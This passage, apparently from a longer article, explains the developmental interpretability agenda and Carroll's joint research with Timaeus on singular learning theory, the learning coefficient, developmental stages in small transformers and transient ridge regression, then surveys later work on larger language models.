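Manifund also used it to work out what Timaeus's early donors would have earned as investors. It credited Timaeus with 20% of the new grant, or $32 million, and divided that by the $599,700 the group had raised in 2023, which gave a 53-fold return. The 20% is a guess, and the calculation measures success at raising money, not whether the research has made AI safer. It does show how far the group had come from a six-month project with four people.

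Carroll does not seem to have moved to Resolution. After the merger, Gradient Institute's *Our Team* still listed him as a researcher, and his profile there still described the joint funding from Timaeus. That description may be out of date, since Timaeus is no longer a separate organisation. Resolution did say other Timaeus researchers would join the founding team, and it has people working remotely from Melbourne, but it did not name them. It is unclear whether Resolution has taken over Timaeus's share of Carroll's funding.

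## What developmental interpretability claimed and what Carroll's joint research found

Developmental interpretability follows the parts of a network as they form, using copies saved during training (checkpoints), whereas mechanistic interpretability usually tries to take apart a finished network. Hoogland and colleagues argued for the developmental approach in their July 2023 agenda post, which Carroll reviewed in draft.

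The working hypothesis was that enough of a network's structure forms in phase transitions to justify organising the research around them. The standard example was the induction head, a part of a transformer (the kind of network behind language models). An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts whatever came next that time. Anthropic researchers had found that induction heads form quite suddenly.

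If structure does form this way, researchers then need to detect the transitions, and the authors proposed doing this with quantities from SLT such as the learning coefficient λ. Researchers also need to interpret each transition by finding which weights changed and what those weights now compute. This should be easier than interpreting a whole network at the end of training, provided that each transition involves only a small part of it. In the last step, which first attracted alignment researchers, developers could use a detected transition as a warning that a dangerous capability or value was forming.

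The authors listed ways developmental interpretability could fail. Most structure might form gradually, or transitions might be so common that nobody could pick out the important ones. Each transition might involve most of the network, or understanding the separate structures might never explain the whole network. Warning of a transition could also come too late. Murfet told a commenter that a transition seemed to show up in λ before it showed up in the network's performance, but he didn't know whether that was early enough to catch a structure as it began to form.

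The alignment researcher John Wentworth thought the post could have made a stronger case. He argued that behaviour changes slowly between transitions and people can extrapolate, so safety work most needs to detect the sudden changes. On this view, a few abrupt transitions would be worth finding even if most structure formed gradually.

### Are they really phase transitions?

A commenter on Timaeus's launch announcement asked whether anyone had established that phase transitions occur when training networks larger than toy models. Many loss curves are S-shaped, with a steep drop between two flatter stretches, but there is a more ordinary explanation. If a network's output depends on a product ab, the gradient for a is proportional to b and vice versa, so both grow slowly while small and then quickly. The commenter suspected that induction heads form in a similar way, without the shift between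 energy minima that occurs in physics.

Murfet replied that people were using "phase transition" to mean two different things. In a dynamical phase transition, the weights are influenced for a time by one critical point of the loss, where the gradient is zero, and then by another. The product example is a transition of this kind. In a Bayesian phase transition, the posterior moves as data accumulate.

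SLT connects transitions in training to transitions in the Bayesian posterior because the same critical points matter for both. If training moves from solution A to a solution B with lower loss and higher λ, the posterior should make the same move at some large number of data points. Researchers can therefore estimate λ for both solutions and compare. Murfet said that the existence of Bayesian transitions in non-toy networks was "not established yet", though he was reasonably confident of it. Even a successful comparison would show only that a Bayesian transition exists between the two solutions, not that it explains what happened in training.

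In a later review of the agenda post, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy called the agenda one of the most interesting in the field but doubted that phase transitions should be at its centre. She thought SLT's potential to explain generalisation mattered more, whether or not transitions were involved. She also said the agenda lacked a link between Bayesian inference and SGD and an account of what makes neural network architectures special, both familiar gaps from earlier debates about SLT.

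### The toy model of superposition

The best early evidence came from the 2023 paper by Chen and colleagues that Carroll and Lau explained in *Growth and Form in a Toy Model of Superposition*. The network compresses six inputs into two numbers and tries to reconstruct them:

f(x) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Each column of W is an arrow in the plane that represents one input. The researchers catalogued 18 low-loss critical points, in which the main arrows point to the corners of a regular polygon. SGD always paused at one of these. In one run, it went from a square to a pentagon by growing a fifth arrow. In the jumps they observed, the loss fell while the estimated λ rose.

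They also tested the free energy formula numerically, which Carroll's thesis had not done. The formula predicted that the posterior would switch from the pentagon to the hexagon at 601 data points, and in sampling it switched at around 600. The approximation was inaccurate with very little data. Carroll and Lau proposed that every dynamical transition has a Bayesian one "standing behind it", and nothing in these experiments contradicted that, but few networks have critical points that anyone can list.

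### Stages in two small transformers

Carroll's next project tested the idea on transformers. In *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied how two networks acquire in-context learning, the ability to pick up a pattern from examples in the input without any change to the weights. The networks were a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters and a smaller model, with about 50,000, that learned linear regression from examples. Carroll helped with the code, experiments and analysis for the regression model.

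To estimate λ at a checkpoint w*, the researchers ran a sampler that wandered around w* with random pushes, drawn towards low loss and held near its starting point. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ [average loss of the samples − loss at w*],

where n is the number of data points and β sets how strongly the sampler favours low loss. In a flat region, the sampler can wander without raising the loss, so the estimate is low. For a regular model with d parameters, the average rise is d/(2nβ) if the tether is weak, which gives λ̂ = d/2, as it should.

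The researchers marked a stage boundary wherever the λ̂ curve briefly levelled off, then looked for matching changes in the network. LM stands for the language model and LR for the regression network.

| Stage | Last step | Change in loss | Change in λ̂ | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Learned which word tends to follow the current one |
| LM2 | 6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Learned common short phrases and began to use word position |
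| LM3 | 8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Formed heads that attend to the previous word |
| LM4 | 17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Formed induction heads |
| LM5 | 50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | Nothing significant found |
| LR1 | 1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | Learned the best guess that ignores the examples |
| LR2 | 40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | Learned to use the examples |
| LR3 | 126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | Got worse on unusually large inputs; many weights fell to zero |
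| LR4 | 320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | The same changes continued and spread to earlier layers |
| LR5 | 500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | Nothing significant found |

Most of the boundaries line up with something recognisable, and other training runs gave similar divisions. In the regression network, standard measures of curvature did not show the boundaries clearly. However, λ is defined at a minimum of the loss, and a network in the middle of training isn't at one. In *Stagewise Development in Neural Networks*, a companion post, Carroll and his co-writers admit to "a slight sleight of hand" here. The falls in λ̂ are also hard to explain, since in the usual tradeoff complexity rises as the loss falls.

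The results led Timaeus to change its terms. In its February 2024 update, it said it had started to write of "developmental stages" instead of phase transitions, because the changes were not necessarily fast when measured in training steps. LR2, for example, lasted 39,000 steps. This is a weaker claim than the original. The stages cover the whole training run, so any structure must form in one of them, and a slow stage lacks the suddenness that Wentworth cared about. The experiment tested whether the boundaries between stages are meaningful, and in these two networks they mostly were. It did not test the idea of a safety warning, since neither network was learning anything dangerous.

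The final version appeared in 2025 under a more cautious title, *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*. It presents its finding as "suggestive evidence" of a link and leaves open whether changes in λ cause changes in structure.

### A general solution that appears and then fades

Carroll led the next paper, which looked closely at a single change of solution. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million parameters. Each training sequence contained 16 pairs (x, y), where x was a random list of eight numbers and

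y = t·x + noise.

The network had to predict each y from the pairs before it. The list of coefficients t, called the task, stayed the same within a sequence but varied between sequences. The researchers drew each task from a fixed set of M tasks, with M between 1 and 32,768. They also trained one further network on an unlimited supply of new tasks.

There are two good ways to solve this problem. A network can memorise the M tasks, check how well each fits the examples so far, and average them with weights proportional to

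exp(−(sum of squared errors) / 2σ²),

where σ² = 0.125 is the variance of the noise. Or it can ignore the list and use ridge regression, which fits a line to the examples and shrinks it slightly towards zero:

t̂ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ XᵀY.

Here X and Y contain the earlier inputs and outputs, and I is the identity matrix.

In one dimension, suppose the memorised tasks are lines through the origin with slopes 1 and 3, and the first example is x = 1, y = 5. The memorising solution gives slope 3, the nearest memorised slope. Ridge regression gives 5/1.125, or about 4.4, which is much better if the true slope is a new one, such as 5. On the training tasks, though, memorising always gives the lowest possible average loss. Its advantage shrinks as M grows, because a long enough list of tasks is almost as varied as an unlimited supply.

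With few tasks, the networks went straight to memorising them. With 362 or more, they approached ridge regression and stayed there. With 16 to 128, they first moved towards ridge regression and then began memorising, so their loss on new tasks fell and later rose again. Panwar and colleagues had noticed this rise in 2024. Carroll's team named it "transient ridge" and set out to explain it.

To compare the networks, they recorded each checkpoint's predictions on the same 512 sequences, all from one task that every network had seen. This turned each checkpoint into a point with 512 × 16 = 8,192 coordinates and each training run into a path. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most, to all the paths at once. The second direction roughly matched the difference between ridge regression and memorising, although the researchers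 had not given the method either solution. When plotted along the first two directions, the paths bent further towards ridge regression as M increased, and for large enough M they ended there. The plot is only a partial picture because these two directions captured just 27.5% of the variation.

The explanation is the one from Carroll's summit talk. If memorising has lower loss but higher λ, the posterior should prefer ridge regression until

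n / log n = (λ_memorise − λ_ridge) / (L_ridge − L_memorise).

More tasks make memorising more complex and reduce its advantage in loss, so the ratio on the right-hand side grows and the switch comes later. In the invented example from the talk, the ratio was 100 and the switch came at about 650 data points. If the gap in λ doubled and the gap in loss halved, the ratio would be 400 and the switch would come at about 3,200. With few enough tasks, memorising is both simpler and more accurate, so ridge regression should never appear. With very many tasks, the switch may come too late to observe.

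The team checked this by estimating λ for the finished networks. The estimate for the memorising networks rose with M and passed the one for ridge regression at about the point where the detour began, as predicted. It then unexpectedly levelled off above M = 32, perhaps because those networks had memorised imperfectly.

This is some of the best evidence that the tradeoff applies to SGD as well as to the posterior. Leon Lang had worried after the summit that SGD would simply stay in the first valley it reached, but here it clearly moved on. However, the argument treats training steps as if they were data points, and it explains the order of events without predicting when the switch will happen. The formula also implies that the networks with 362 or more tasks should eventually memorise, but they showed no sign of leaving ridge regression. Carroll and colleagues left open whether these networks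 had too little capacity or training time, or whether SGD differs from Bayesian learning in a way that matters here.

### From regression to alignment

A month later Carroll and seven co-authors applied the same reasoning to alignment in a position paper, *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland et al., 2025). They point out that two networks can do equally well on their training data but compute their answers differently, so they may behave differently in new situations. Tests of behaviour alone may miss this. Since most alignment methods affect a network's structure only indirectly, through the data, Carroll and his co-authors conclude that alignment needs a science of how data shapes structure and how structure determines behaviour.

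They worry most that a model may learn misaligned behaviour even if its training data specify the intended behaviour perfectly. If the intended behaviour is complex and a misaligned shortcut is simpler and slightly less accurate, the posterior may give the shortcut more weight when data are limited. They cite the regression experiment as evidence that SGD can behave similarly.

The experiment shows that a simpler solution can come first, but not that the simpler solution is the bad one. Ridge regression, the simpler solution, was the one that worked on new tasks, and further training destroyed it. The paper's case that misaligned behaviour is usually simpler than aligned behaviour rests instead on the complexity of human values, which is plausible but hasn't been measured with λ.

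The authors answer two objections. The first is that trial and error will be enough. They reply that engineers first built steam engines that way but needed thermodynamics once they pushed them to dangerous pressures. The second is that networks are too complicated to understand. They point to recent progress in interpretability but concede that the understanding safety requires may be out of reach.

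They also called for work on "patterning", which means designing data to produce a particular structure, and on reinforcement learning, where a model's actions affect the data it learns from. Others have since worked on both, in *Patterning* (2026) and *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026).

### Larger models

Carroll did not co-write the papers that provide the evidence from larger models. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues measured λ for single attention heads in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2025), but still in a two-layer model. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025), by Urdshals, Lau and others, used a sampler that adapts its step sizes. By late 2026, researchers had applied λ and related measurements to language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and to a reward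 model with 9 billion.

It is still unclear how much structure forms abruptly. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) uses a different measure from λ and reports a sharp change between steps 256 and 512 in how a 1.4-billion-parameter model processes information across its layers. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) found that distinctions that depend on a single word, such as positive or negative sentiment, emerged within 1,000 training steps, while those that depend on several words emerged gradually. This suggests that the agenda's original hypothesis holds for some abilities and not others.

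Opinions of λ itself also vary. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats it as a successful measure of a model's effective complexity, while *Math for AI safety* (2026) repeats the old caveat about SGD.

The most direct test is Ji, Wang and Sun's *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026). They used Pythia-1B, an open language model with 154 public checkpoints, and the task of closing nested brackets correctly. They first identified 26 of the model's 144 components as the circuit for this task by removing or altering parts of the model and observing the effect. They could then compare the geometry with a mechanism they had found independently.

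They found a serious problem with the usual estimator. At standard settings, the sampler moved each weight by several times its typical size, which was enough to change the model's predictions. Constraining the sampler tightly enough to prevent this produced an estimate that reflected little besides the prior. They therefore restricted their own measurements to the region where the predictions stayed the same. Ordinary curvature accounted for almost all of the estimate there, and at one representative setting the correction for higher-order effects was only 0.03% of it. This is a problem for SLT, because its main appeal is that it captures what curvature misses.

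Unlike any of the local measurements, the usual estimator tracked the model's growing ability to represent the distance back to the last unclosed bracket. It may therefore be a useful signal in large models even when it does not measure the λ in Watanabe's theorems.

Geometry matched mechanism, but only to a limited extent. When a component's curvature changed between checkpoints, the effect of removing it tended to change too, with a median correlation of 0.51. But Ji and colleagues found almost the same correlation, 0.50, when they compared each component's curvature with the typical removal effect across the whole model, so much of the match was a trend the components shared. At the end of training, estimates of λ ranked the components in much the same order as the effects of removing them, with a correlation of 0.64. The correlation fell to 0.16 on brackets in natural text, where the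 researchers had not mapped the circuit.
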